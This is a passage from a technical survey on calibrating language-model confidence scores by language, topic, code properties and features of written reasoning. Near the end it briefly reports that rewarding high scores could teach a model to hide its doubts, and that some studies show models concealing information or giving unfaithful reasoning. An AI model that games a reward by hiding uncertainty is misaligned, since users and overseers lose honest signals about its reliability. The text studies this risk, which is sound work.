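Software can usually detect the language of a prompt, and the people who write in that language rely on the answers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Final Layer* that calibration error also differs by language. They tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families on human-translated multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. On one question set, LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% across the other 14 languages.

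The size and direction of the problem depended on the model. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Qwen3, whose training text spans 119 languages, had almost the same error in English (12.1%) as elsewhere (13.7%), and Olmo3 was slightly worse in English. So language contexts chosen for one model may not suit its replacement.

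"Not English" is also too broad a context. LLaMA3's calibration error was 10.5% in Portuguese, 25.8% in German and 41.9% in Chinese. In Yoruba it was only 8.2%, but the model answered just 27% of the questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its low confidence scores in Yoruba were therefore accurate but of little use.

One correction for all languages did not work well. Fitting a single temperature raised LLaMA3's average error on fresh questions from 22.4% to 23.4%, and a more flexible common curve lowered it only to 20.2%. Zhou and colleagues reached 3.1% by fitting a separate curve for each language and taking confidence from intermediate layers of the model, also chosen by language. Part of that gain does not depend on knowing the language, since using intermediate layers chosen for all languages together, with one common curve, lowered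 the error to 9.6%.

The method still worked when some language tags were wrong, partly because similar layers work best for similar languages. The gap between languages also appeared when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. Its error on open questions, averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages.

For rare languages, the obstacle is a lack of labelled examples. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2026) found in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* that a small set of cheaply translated examples improved calibration. Their models were older and small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Translated questions also reflect what English speakers ask, which may not be what speakers of the other language want to know.

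### The form of the request and the user

The wording of a prompt appears to have little effect on calibration. *I-CALM* tested five phrasings of the prompt in each subject, and the confidence intervals for the calibration measures overlapped. A context such as "politely worded" would therefore use up labels for no benefit.

The evidence on multiple-choice and open questions is harder to interpret. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one question set and applied them to another. For the correction without groups, fitting on MMLU-Pro and applying the result to MMLU, which is also multiple choice, gave a Brier score of 0.142, only slightly worse than the 0.137 from fitting on MMLU itself. A correction fitted on TriviaQA's short answers scored 0.195 on MMLU. But the TriviaQA correction also did poorly on PopQA, another short-answer set, scoring 0.242 against 0.148 for PopQA's own correction.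 The sets differ in subject and difficulty as well as form, so the comparison doesn't show how much form contributes. A service that handles both kinds of request might still list them separately, because the kind of request is always known when it answers.

Benchmark questions don't come from users, so experiments on them reveal little about user attributes. There is still reason to expect some effect, because clinicians and patients ask different questions about the same illness, and a dose that is right for an adult may be wrong for a child. A login can reliably supply a person's role, but guessing age or sex from someone's writing is unreliable and intrusive. A service needs its own graded answers to find out whether adding role as a context helps once it already uses topic and language.

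### Making groups when no label exists

Sometimes the context labels already exist as metadata, such as a user's language setting or the subject heading of an exam question. Using them requires no extra labeling, but they cover only what someone chose to record.

Clustering can create topics from the text alone. Fedorova and colleagues used an encoder model to turn each question into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that questions with similar meanings got similar lists. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and fitted a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to them, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of distributions, up to 60. Each distribution defined a group, and a question joined every group for which its membership probability was high enough, so groups could overlap. They did all this on a separate sample, without using information about which answers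 were correct, and then froze the result.

On MMLU, the procedure produced 39 groups, which the researchers compared with the official subjects. One group contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions. About 38% of the questions belonged to more than one group. The procedure didn't name the groups, so the researchers named them based on their typical words and questions.

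Detommaso and colleagues also clustered prompts, and they proposed annotation as an alternative. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics or requires at least high-school knowledge, and each question defines a group. In their test, the model instead picked topics from a list, and its choices did not always match MMLU's official topics. On the official medicine questions, a correction that used the model's choices reduced the group error from 0.0623 to 0.0064, but a single curve without any topics reduced it to 0.0070, so annotation helped very little in medicine.

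| Way to make groups | Cost | Delay | Readability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metadata | Almost none | None | High | High, until someone redefines the categories |
| Clustering | One embedding per prompt | Small | Low, until someone names the clusters | Fixed for a given prompt, but weak on new kinds of question |
| Yes-or-no questions | At least one extra model call per prompt | Larger | High | Depends on the annotating model |

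Clusters can work poorly on new questions. When Fedorova and colleagues moved topic corrections between question sets, the corrected scores had a worse Brier score than the raw ones in three of the twelve moves, all of them to or from PopQA. The weakness of annotation is that the groups depend on the annotating model. In the same study, using questions about the reasoning behind an answer, a model with 31 billion parameters produced more useful groups than one with 4 billion. A service that replaces its annotator should therefore expect some pairs to change groups.

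Unlike these methods, the one that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) propose in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* looks for errors directly. They argue that the regions where a model is over- or underconfident need not match any metadata or category that a person would think of. Their method subtracts the score from the outcome for each labelled answer and trains a small network to arrange the questions so that neighbours have errors in the same direction. Averaging these differences over neighbours estimates the local error. A penalty keeps the network from isolating single questions, whose errors may be due to chance. On artificial data with three hidden clusters, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. Across four benchmarks and twelve language models, hidden regions were common but not universal, and some models erred in much the same direction everywhere.

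Drawing the regions uses up labels, and checking the regions requires new ones. The regions also have no names, so nobody can say who relies on them. They may be most useful as a source of ideas. Someone can read the questions in a region, work out what they have in common, and turn that into a yes-or-no question.

### A test on program code

Generated code suits an experiment on contexts because running it settles whether it works and several of its properties are easy to measure. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) used three open models: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has 1,055 recent Python problems, MultiPL-E has 2,952 fairly simple tasks translated into many programming languages, and McEval has 1,707 tasks in 40 languages. Each model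 wrote ten solutions to every problem, for a total of 171,420. They counted a solution as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests. They kept all solutions and translations of a problem together in either the fitting set or the test set.

The initial score was the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens (pieces of text) it generated, including its reasoning. In a check with Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, this worked better than averaging over the code alone or over the last 40 tokens. The groups were based on the code's complexity, length and programming language. The request normally specifies the language, but length and complexity are known only once the code is written.

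Campos and colleagues compared ordinary corrections with four that use groups. The table gives the Brier skill score, which is 1 for perfect confidence scores, 0 for a constant score equal to the overall share correct, and negative for scores worse than that constant. Platt scaling, an ordinary correction, fits a single S-shaped curve. The linear and logistic regressions add an adjustment for each group and are meant to achieve multiaccuracy. IGHB and IGLB, described in a later section, correct each group's scores at particular levels and are meant to achieve multicalibration.

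| Benchmark and model | Raw | Platt | Linear | Logistic | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | −0.543 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.306 | 0.232 | 0.480 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.075 | 0.187 | 0.721 | 0.733 | 0.412 | 0.764 |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3-Coder | −0.350 | 0.064 | 0.304 | −0.039 | −0.237 | 0.221 |
| MultiPL-E, GPT-OSS | −2.073 | 0.069 | 0.115 | −0.024 | −1.856 | 0.103 |
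| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek | −1.634 | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.010 | −0.747 | 0.151 |
| McEval, Qwen3-Coder | −0.243 | 0.160 | 0.297 | 0.038 | −0.122 | 0.317 |
| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.228 | 0.097 | 0.251 | −0.092 | −0.038 | 0.258 |
| McEval, DeepSeek | −0.670 | 0.093 | 0.447 | 0.312 | −0.039 | 0.479 |

(There is no row for DeepSeek on LiveCodeBench because the researchers could not reliably extract its code.)

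Linear regression and IGLB beat Platt scaling in all eight rows. The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, may be partly trivial, because when that model failed it had mostly produced no runnable code, and a group for very short code would easily pick up such cases.

The other two grouped methods often did worse than Platt scaling, which uses no groups. Logistic regression did worse in six rows and IGHB in seven, so good contexts do not guarantee a better score. Logistic regression still separated working from faulty code. For Qwen3-Coder on MultiPL-E, a cut-off at 0.50 classified 74.4% of the solutions correctly, against 61.6% with Platt scaling, but the probabilities were inaccurate. IGHB may have done poorly partly because its tolerance allows a typical error of about 0.32, even in a group containing half of all pairs.

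Campos and colleagues refitted the better methods on McEval with some of the groups left out to see which groups mattered. When they used only one kind of group, programming language helped most and complexity least. The best pair was language and length, and the worst was complexity and length, probably because long code tends to be complex. Using all three kinds together worked best.

The group errors for Qwen3-Coder on McEval show why language was so useful.

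| Group | Raw | Platt | Linear | Logistic | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Python | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.076 | 0.027 |
| Lua | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| High complexity | 0.261 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| Low complexity | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

For Rust, the typical miss was about 0.75 in the raw scores and 0.50 after Platt scaling, so even the scaled score would be useless to a Rust programmer. Using groups reduced the miss to about 0.19, which is much better but still large. That figure is also imprecise, because Rust has only about 43 problems if McEval spreads them evenly over its languages, and ten solutions to one problem provide less information than solutions to ten different problems. In Lua, however, Platt scaling did as well as IGLB.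 Logistic regression was worse than Platt scaling in Python and in every group based on complexity or length.

### Choosing contexts for a medical service

Suppose a service answers medical questions from patients and clinicians. After applying an ordinary calibration correction to its confidence scores, the staff grade 1,000 answers that score about 0.80 and find that 800 are correct. They then review the candidate contexts.

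| Candidate (invented figures) | How the system knows | Graded answers | Share correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a medicine or dose | Yes-or-no question | 240 | 0.70 | Include |
| About a child | Yes-or-no question | 150 | 0.70 | Include |
| About a medicine or dose for a child | Both of the above | 45 | 0.60 | Include, grade more |
| In Spanish | Language detector | 200 | 0.73 | Include |
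| From a clinician's account | Login | 300 | 0.81 | Check only |
| Politely worded | Yes-or-no question | 500 | 0.80 | Leave out |
| Hard | No agreed rule | – | – | Replace |
| In Haitian Creole | Language detector | 8 | 0.50 | Too few labels |

Questions about medicines pass every test. A wrong dose can injure someone, and the score is ten points too high on 240 answers, where chance would usually account for an error of about three points. Children's doses get their own context because a score can be accurate in each of two contexts and still be wrong where they overlap, and a mistake here may do the most harm. The score is already accurate for clinicians, so the staff don't fit a correction for them, but they keep checking it because clinicians act on the answers.

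The context "hard" fails because two nurses who sort the same questions agree on only 62% of them. The staff try "involves more than one illness or medicine" instead. The nurses agree on 94% of the questions, and only 126 of the 180 answers in this context are correct, so the staff include it. One short call to an annotating model can answer all the yes-or-no questions at once. The staff keep the version of that model fixed because a new version might sort the questions differently.

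Haitian Creole speakers rely on the service as much as anyone, but eight graded answers are too few for the staff to tell whether the score is wrong. If the true accuracy of the Creole answers were 80%, four or fewer of the eight would still be correct about 6% of the time. The staff could start with labels from translated questions and replace them with real ones as they come in. Until then, the service could give its Creole answers without a score and have a person review them.

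## Telling a hard subject from a wrong answer

A score of 0.30 on a citation can have two explanations. The model may get most citations wrong, so that any citation it gives should score about 0.30. Or something about this citation may suggest that the model made it up. The difference matters to a mathematician deciding which of ten references to look up first. If all ten score 0.30 because citations are usually wrong, the scores don't help her choose.

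Calibration by subject does not ensure that scores distinguish a hard subject from a wrong answer. For citations, it requires the scores to match the share of citations that are correct, and a score based only on the subject can meet that requirement.

### Two calibrated scores for the same citations

Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests for a citation, and 300 of the answers are right. Score A is 0.30 for every answer. Score B also depends on whether the model gives the same reference when asked again.

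| Invented figures | Answers | Right | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reference when asked again | 300 | 240 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Different reference | 700 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.086 |
| All citations | 1,000 | 300 | Brier score 0.210 | Brier score 0.103 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated on citations, so their group calibration error is zero. But a mathematician who relies only on answers scoring at least 0.75 gets no references with score A. With score B she gets 300, of which 60 are wrong, and misses only 60 of the right ones.

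Dividing the subject more finely would improve score A only to the extent that the model's accuracy differs between the parts. If the model answers about 30% of questions correctly in both algebra and analysis, calibrating on each separately leaves every score at 0.30.

### Grouping loss

The error that remains in score A is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a test that gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6. The test is calibrated, since 60% of them have cancer. But if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the figure is off by 0.4 for every patient.

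Formally, grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among pairs with the same score. If q(X) is the true probability that the completion in pair X is correct, and C(X) is the share correct among all pairs with the same score as X, then

GL(f) = E[ (q(X) − C(X))² ].

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a variance term, which consists of grouping loss and irreducible chance. If every citation is already settled as right or wrong, the irreducible part is zero, so the Brier score of a calibrated confidence score is entirely grouping loss.

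Nobody can observe q(X) for a single pair, so nobody can measure grouping loss directly. One can, however, sort the answers with the same score into regions and compare the share correct in each. The variance between regions is a lower bound on the grouping loss. For score A, the split in the table gives

0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.107,

which is the difference between the two Brier scores. A poor choice of regions gives a low bound even when the loss is large. Small regions also differ by chance, and rounding scores into wide bins creates differences that the original scores already reflected. Perez-Lebel and colleagues adjust their estimate for both effects.

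Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of grouping loss in language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They used a database of facts to build about 10,000 questions each on when a person was born, who founded a business and who composed a piece of music. They obtained confidence scores in two ways, by asking the model for a number and by checking whether its repeated answers agreed.

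For Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates, the scores based on agreement looked close to calibrated overall. Their calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It was also better for famous people than for obscure ones.

Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to look for groups of questions on which the scores erred in similar ways, using the model's internal representation of each question as input. They compared a single calibration curve for all questions with a separate curve for each of eight groups. The effects were largest for composers.

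| Composer questions | Grouping loss, raw | Grouping loss, one curve | Grouping loss, curve per group | Brier score, one curve | Brier score, curve per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, asked for a number | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.36 | 30.06 | 28.81 |
| Mistral-7B, asked for a number | 9.55 | 9.13 | 0.89 | 34.10 | 26.61 |
| LLaMA-7B, agreement | 4.67 | 8.83 | 0.93 | 33.94 | 27.06 |
| Mistral-7B, agreement | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 20.27 | 18.98 |

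(These figures are multiplied by 100 and apparently count the squared error twice, once for "correct" and once for "wrong", so they are not comparable with the other Brier scores here.)

A single curve removed nearly all of the calibration error but little or none of the grouping loss, and in the third row the estimated grouping loss nearly doubled. Separate curves reduced the grouping loss in every row. The zero in the last row means only that no further loss was detected using these groups. On birth dates and founders, there was usually much less to gain.

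But the groups were based only on the question, so different answers to the same question always fell into the same group. The method could learn that answers about obscure composers should get lower scores, but not that one name was more likely to be invented than another. It also had no advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue.

### How much the question alone can predict

Many methods for detecting hallucinations may succeed partly by recognising hard questions. They are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

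In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's answer or internal state. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

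Much of this came from knowing the domain. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test questions came from domains absent from training. The AUROC of a classifier that used LLaMA's internal state fell less, from 0.89 to 0.70. This suggests that the internal state holds some information about what the model knows, but the 0.89 greatly overstated how much.

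Sampling several answers to each question gives a more direct test. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an easy question and a hard one, with ten answers each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, although the score is useless for choosing among the answers to either question.

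They found a similar pattern in five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They based their measure of certainty on how far the model's most probable next token stood out from less probable ones, averaged over the response. A right answer had higher certainty than a wrong one 80.1% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question. The pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected this weakness, because about 99% of the pairs it compared came from different questions.

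Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens gave a good idea of which questions the model would tend to get right, but was close to useless for telling right from wrong answers to the same question. A short stretch at the end of the response worked better for that than an opening of the same length. Certainty over the final answer alone gave an average AUROC of 0.633, which is still weak.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes checking a confidence score only on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The larger the difference in confidence, the more often the higher-scoring answer was the right one. A developer who wants to know whether a score detects invented answers should therefore sample several answers per question, because in a test with one answer per question, a score can do well just by being lower on hard questions.

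### Contexts from the answer and its reasoning

A context can depend on anything the system can observe by the time it assigns the score, including the answer. Detommaso and colleagues note that clustering can use the completion and the initial score as well as the prompt. Manggala and colleagues embed the question and answer together and divide the embedding space into regions, each with its own correction. Two answers to the same question can then fall into different groups. If the question is long and the answers are short, though, their embeddings will probably be similar and place them in the same group.

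Many current models also write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. It may contain a guess, a correction or a second candidate that the final answer omits. Fedorova and colleagues use such features, as well as topics, as contexts.

Their distinction between external and internal importance explains why. Medicine is externally important because people rely on the score there. Nobody particularly needs a score to be calibrated on "answers whose reasoning mentions two candidates", so that context is worth adding only if it is internally important, meaning that it reveals errors that the existing contexts miss.

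The formal definition refers to the procedure that corrects one group at one score level at a time. Each correction, or patch, goes where it reduces the error most, and the procedure stops once every group is within the tolerance. Additional groups are internally important if at least one of these conditions holds:

- At some step of the run with the original groups, a patch on an additional group would have been worth more than the patch the procedure chose.
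- When that run ends, the score is still outside the tolerance on an additional group.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups can lower the final Brier score only if they are internally important. The argument is short. If neither condition holds, the procedure with the extra groups chooses the same patches in the same order and stops at the same point, so the final score is identical. (Ties go to the original groups.)

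Internal importance does not guarantee an improvement, though, because the procedure picks the best patch at each step, which may prevent better ones later. Their counterexample has three equally common cases and a tolerance of 0.2. The original list has one group, containing cases 1 and 2, and the additional group contains all three.

| Case | True probability | Initial score | Final score, original group | Final score, with the additional group |
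|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Brier score | | 0.560 | 0.133 | 0.320 |

With the original group, the procedure corrects cases 1 and 2 separately, and each patch lowers the Brier score by 0.213. With the additional group, it can also raise cases 1 and 3 together from 0.2 to 0.8, their average true probability, which lowers the Brier score by 0.240. The procedure chooses this patch because the immediate gain is larger, and cases 1 and 3 happen to end up with the same confidence score as case 2. The remaining errors are within the tolerance, so the procedure stops.

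Cases 1 and 2 now have the same score and belong to the same groups, so every later patch changes both scores by the same amount, even though one answer is certainly right and the other certainly wrong. A stricter tolerance would not undo this damage. Developers therefore have to test each new context on fresh answers to see whether it helps.

### Ten questions about the reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues ran that test with Qwen3-8B on the four question sets from the previous section. To get the initial score, they showed the model each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They then divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

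A larger model, Gemma4-31B, then read the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. It did not receive the original question, the initial score or any indication of whether the answer was right. For each of the ten questions, the answers that received a yes formed one group.

| Does the reasoning … | Share of 14,609 test answers |
|---|---|
| express uncertainty about the answer or a fact it needs? | 53% |
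| eliminate a candidate answer for a stated reason? | 51% |
| end with a firm answer while leaving its own doubts unresolved? | 47% |
| treat at least two answers or interpretations as plausible? | 45% |
| admit to guessing, assuming or barely remembering a needed fact? | 36% |
| retract or materially revise an earlier claim? | 27% |
| check a key step independently? | 17% |
| find a fault in the question? | 8% |
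| state high confidence? | 3% |
| leave a contradiction unresolved? | 3% |

The wording of these questions excludes some superficial matches. Writing "wait" counts as a correction only if the model revises something, and going through the options of a multiple-choice question does not count as treating them as plausible.

After calibration by topic, 87 MMLU answers about computer security had scores between 0.70 and 0.80. Their average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct, so the scores looked accurate. But the 34 answers whose reasoning treated several options as plausible had an average score of 75.6%, and only 17 (50.0%) were correct. The other 53 had an average score of 76.4%, and 48 (90.6%) were correct.

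In terms of grouping loss, this yes-or-no question accounts for about a fifth of the variance left among the 87 answers. Fedorova and colleagues presumably chose the example because it was striking, and the 50.0% figure, based on 34 answers, has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. The results for whole question sets are better evidence. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions after the same procedure used topics, reasoning or both.

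| Question set | Topics only | Reasoning only | Both | Reduction from adding reasoning to topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 11.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 15.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 12.4% |
| PopQA | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 4.5% |

Adding reasoning to topics helped on all four sets. On the first three, reasoning alone did almost as well as both together, with differences smaller than the standard errors of about 0.004. On PopQA, topics were more useful than reasoning.

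Reasoning groups also corrected some topic errors without any information about topics. In six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues selected, a single calibration curve gave scores that were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not, so one correction could help in all six. On PopQA, however, reasoning groups did not work as well as topic groups in the worst topic, where the typical miss was 0.44 with reasoning alone and 0.30 with topics alone. A service that needs accurate scores on medicine should therefore keep medicine as one of its calibration groups.

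The results depended on which model labelled the reasoning. With both kinds of group, the Brier score on MMLU was 0.112 when Gemma labelled Qwen3-8B's reasoning, 0.121 when Qwen3-8B labelled its own, and 0.124 when the smaller Qwen3-4B did the labelling. Another method needed no labelling model and used only the length of the reasoning and how often words such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think" appeared. Combined with topics, these features gave about 60% of the improvement on the first three sets (0.118 on MMLU, for example) but little on PopQA.

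Fedorova and colleagues also tried the method on judgements of whether a response to a user's request was unsafe. The original ten questions barely helped, with a Brier score of 0.106 compared with 0.107 for topics alone. Adding five questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way to cause harm, lowered it to 0.102, so questions about reasoning seem to need some fitting to the task. However, the error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106 even though the average improved.

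In the main experiment, the model that produced the initial score did not see the reasoning, so some of the improvement may come simply from giving the system more information. A scorer that read the reasoning might have achieved part of the improvement without reasoning groups, though it would still have needed calibration on topics.

Qwen3-8B also gave only one answer to each question, so reasoning that weighs two candidates may indicate that a question is harder than others on its topic, rather than which of several answers to it is wrong. Either kind of information is useful to someone reading a single answer, and neither is available from the topic alone. But the experiment does not show that these contexts would help to choose between "1912" and "1921" when the model gives both.

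### Using the corrections on other questions

Topic groups made from one question set can fit another badly, but hedging may mean much the same thing in trivia as in chemistry. Fedorova and colleagues included the reasoning groups when they applied corrections from one question set to another. Four of the twelve combinations show the range of results.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Raw Brier score | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
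|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |

Correcting by both topic and reasoning did better than correcting by topic alone in all twelve combinations, and correcting by reasoning alone did better than using both in eleven. The most encouraging result is in the second row, where reasoning corrections fitted on short trivia answers gave a Brier score of 0.128 on multiple-choice exam questions, almost as good as topic corrections fitted on those exam questions (0.127).

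In the last row, the correction was fitted on PopQA, where most answers are wrong, and even with the reasoning groups it left the MMLU scores slightly worse than the raw ones. Hedged answers may be less reliable than confident ones in both sets, but the share of each that is correct can differ greatly between the sets. A service that receives a new kind of question therefore still needs some labeled examples of it.

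### When the written reasoning is misleading

One objection is that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues cite several studies that support this. In some, a hint in the prompt influenced the answer but the reasoning did not mention it. In another, changing the intermediate steps did not consistently change the answer. Other models reached correct answers through invalid reasoning.

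They reply that the method needs only a stable statistical link between something visible in the text and the errors in the score, not an accurate account of the model's internal process. If answers that follow a retraction are wrong more often than their scores suggest, the correction works even if the retraction played no part in producing the answer. Confident wording could also be linked to errors. If a model exaggerates its certainty when it is unsure, a question that detects the exaggeration could identify unreliable answers.

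This reply is convincing as long as the link lasts, but there is limited evidence that it does. The transfer tests changed the questions but always used Qwen3-8B to answer them. A new version of a model may write shorter reasoning or hedge by default, and the old corrections would then be applied to answers they don't fit.

The computer security example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a new version of the model is right just as often but no longer writes down the alternatives it considers. All 87 answers would fall into the group without competing candidates and score about 0.91, although only 75% would be correct. These scores would be worse than scores that ignored the written reasoning.

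Fedorova and colleagues never use the score as a reward, because training on it could cause this change. If a model were rewarded more for answers with high scores, it could learn to leave out expressions of doubt, which is easier than being right more often. They cite two studies as evidence that training can encourage models to conceal information.

Keeping the confidence score out of the reward may not be enough, because the score can still influence training indirectly. Developers might use it to choose between versions of a model, or train the next version only on answers that scored well. Both practices favour reasoning that looks reliable. Training for other purposes can also change what a model writes down, even if nobody involved has seen the score.

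## How fine to make the groups

The staff of the medical service could keep dividing their contexts. A score of 0.80 that is right for questions about medicines is useful to a nurse, and one that is right for questions about antibiotic doses for infants is more useful. But each division leaves fewer graded answers in each group. If the staff kept dividing until each pair had its own group, each correction would rest on at most one label.

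### Counting the labels

A gap between score and accuracy is worth correcting only if it is unlikely to be noise. When 80% of n answers are correct, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.4/√n. A gap of five percentage points equals two standard errors when

2 × 0.4/√n = 0.05, which gives n = 256.

Each group needs 256 graded answers at each score level. Twenty separate subjects with ten score levels each make 200 cells, which need 51,200 graded answers if the answers are spread evenly across them.

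In practice, the cells fill very unevenly. If a subject gets 2% of the questions and 5% of its answers fall at a given score level, that cell holds one question-answer pair in a thousand, and staff would have to grade about 256,000 randomly chosen answers to fill it. They can avoid most of this grading by choosing which answers to grade, since each answer's group and initial score are available beforehand.

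Even with 256 labels, a true gap of exactly five points will measure less than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 500 labels. Larger gaps take far fewer labels to detect, and 64 are enough for a gap of ten points.

Overlapping groups need fewer labels because each label counts toward several groups. For example, if a Spanish question about law asks for a citation, its graded answer counts toward the Spanish, law and citation groups. The table assumes 20 subjects, five languages and two kinds of request, with questions spread evenly across them.

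| Design | Share of pairs in the smallest cell | Labels for 256 per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, 10 levels | 1 in 2,000 | 512,000 |
| Subjects only, 10 levels | 1 in 200 | 51,200 |
| All 27 contexts as overlapping groups, 10 levels | 1 in 200 | 51,200 |
| The same 27 groups, 3 levels | 1 in 60 | 15,360 |
| The same 27 groups, averages only | 1 in 20 | 5,120 |
| Six broad overlapping groups with a quarter of the pairs each, 3 levels | 1 in 12 | 3,072 |

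Grouping by language and kind of request as well as by subject requires no extra labels, because the subjects are the smallest groups and determine the total number of labels needed.

With fewer levels, answers scoring 0.70 and 0.95 may share a level, and their errors can then cancel. A correction that uses only group averages is designed to achieve multiaccuracy, and checking for multiaccuracy revealed none of the errors in the earlier example of medicine and law. Still, using fewer levels may do little harm in practice. On MMLU, Detommaso and colleagues obtained a Brier score of 0.224 with group averages and 0.225 with a level-by-level method that had safeguards against noise, averaged over four language models. Without the safeguards, the level-by-level method scored 0.252, which was worse than binning without any groups (0.230). One safeguard is to correct all answers in a group that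 score *at most* 0.40, say, instead of only those that score 0.40, so that each correction uses more labels.

Greater precision also requires many more labels in theory. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of labels needed in the worst case grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. As in the bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of labels depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. A related bound in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) has a separate term for the number of groups, in which the logarithm multiplies only 1/ε².

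This seems to contradict the table, where every small subject needs its own labels, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* defines error differently. It multiplies each group's error by the group's share of all pairs. If the limit ε is 0.05, a subject with 5% of the questions can never exceed it, however bad its scores are. So adding groups requires few extra labels only if the scores in small groups don't have to be accurate.

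### Separate cells or overlapping groups

A partition puts each pair in exactly one group, or cell. If the score is calibrated in every cell, it is also calibrated in any group made of whole cells. For example, if Spanish and English are the only two languages, a score calibrated on "law in Spanish" and "law in English" is also calibrated on law. Fitting is also simple, because correcting the score in one cell doesn't change it in the others.

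The drawback of giving each combination of contexts its own cell is that the number of cells grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no contexts make 1,024 cells, and an eleventh doubles the number. Calibrating within each cell also doesn't ensure calibration on properties that weren't used to define the cells. For example, scores calibrated separately for each of 20 subjects can still be too high for Spanish speakers in all 20.

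With overlapping groups, an eleventh context adds just one group. But lowering the scores for law also lowers them for Spanish questions about law, so the fitting procedure may have to return to groups it has already corrected. Calibrating on overlapping groups also doesn't guarantee calibration on their intersections, as the example of French questions about French law showed, and calibration error can differ greatly between intersections. In survey data, *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured overconfidence of 0.049 for Hispanic people with at most a high-school education and 0.116 for Hispanic college graduates.

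With only a few contexts, there is no need to choose. Three yes-or-no contexts make eight combinations, and calibrating these at three score levels takes about 6,100 labels if the labels are spread evenly. A service that can collect that many may as well calibrate on every combination.

Software can also learn a partition from data, and then the partition's quality matters as well as the number of groups. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a limit on the error in each learned group. The limit loosens as the learned partition gets further from the ideal one. When the groups are similar in size, the amount it loosens at a given distance is proportional to the number of groups, so a finer partition has to be closer to the ideal to give the same limit.

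### QA-calibration

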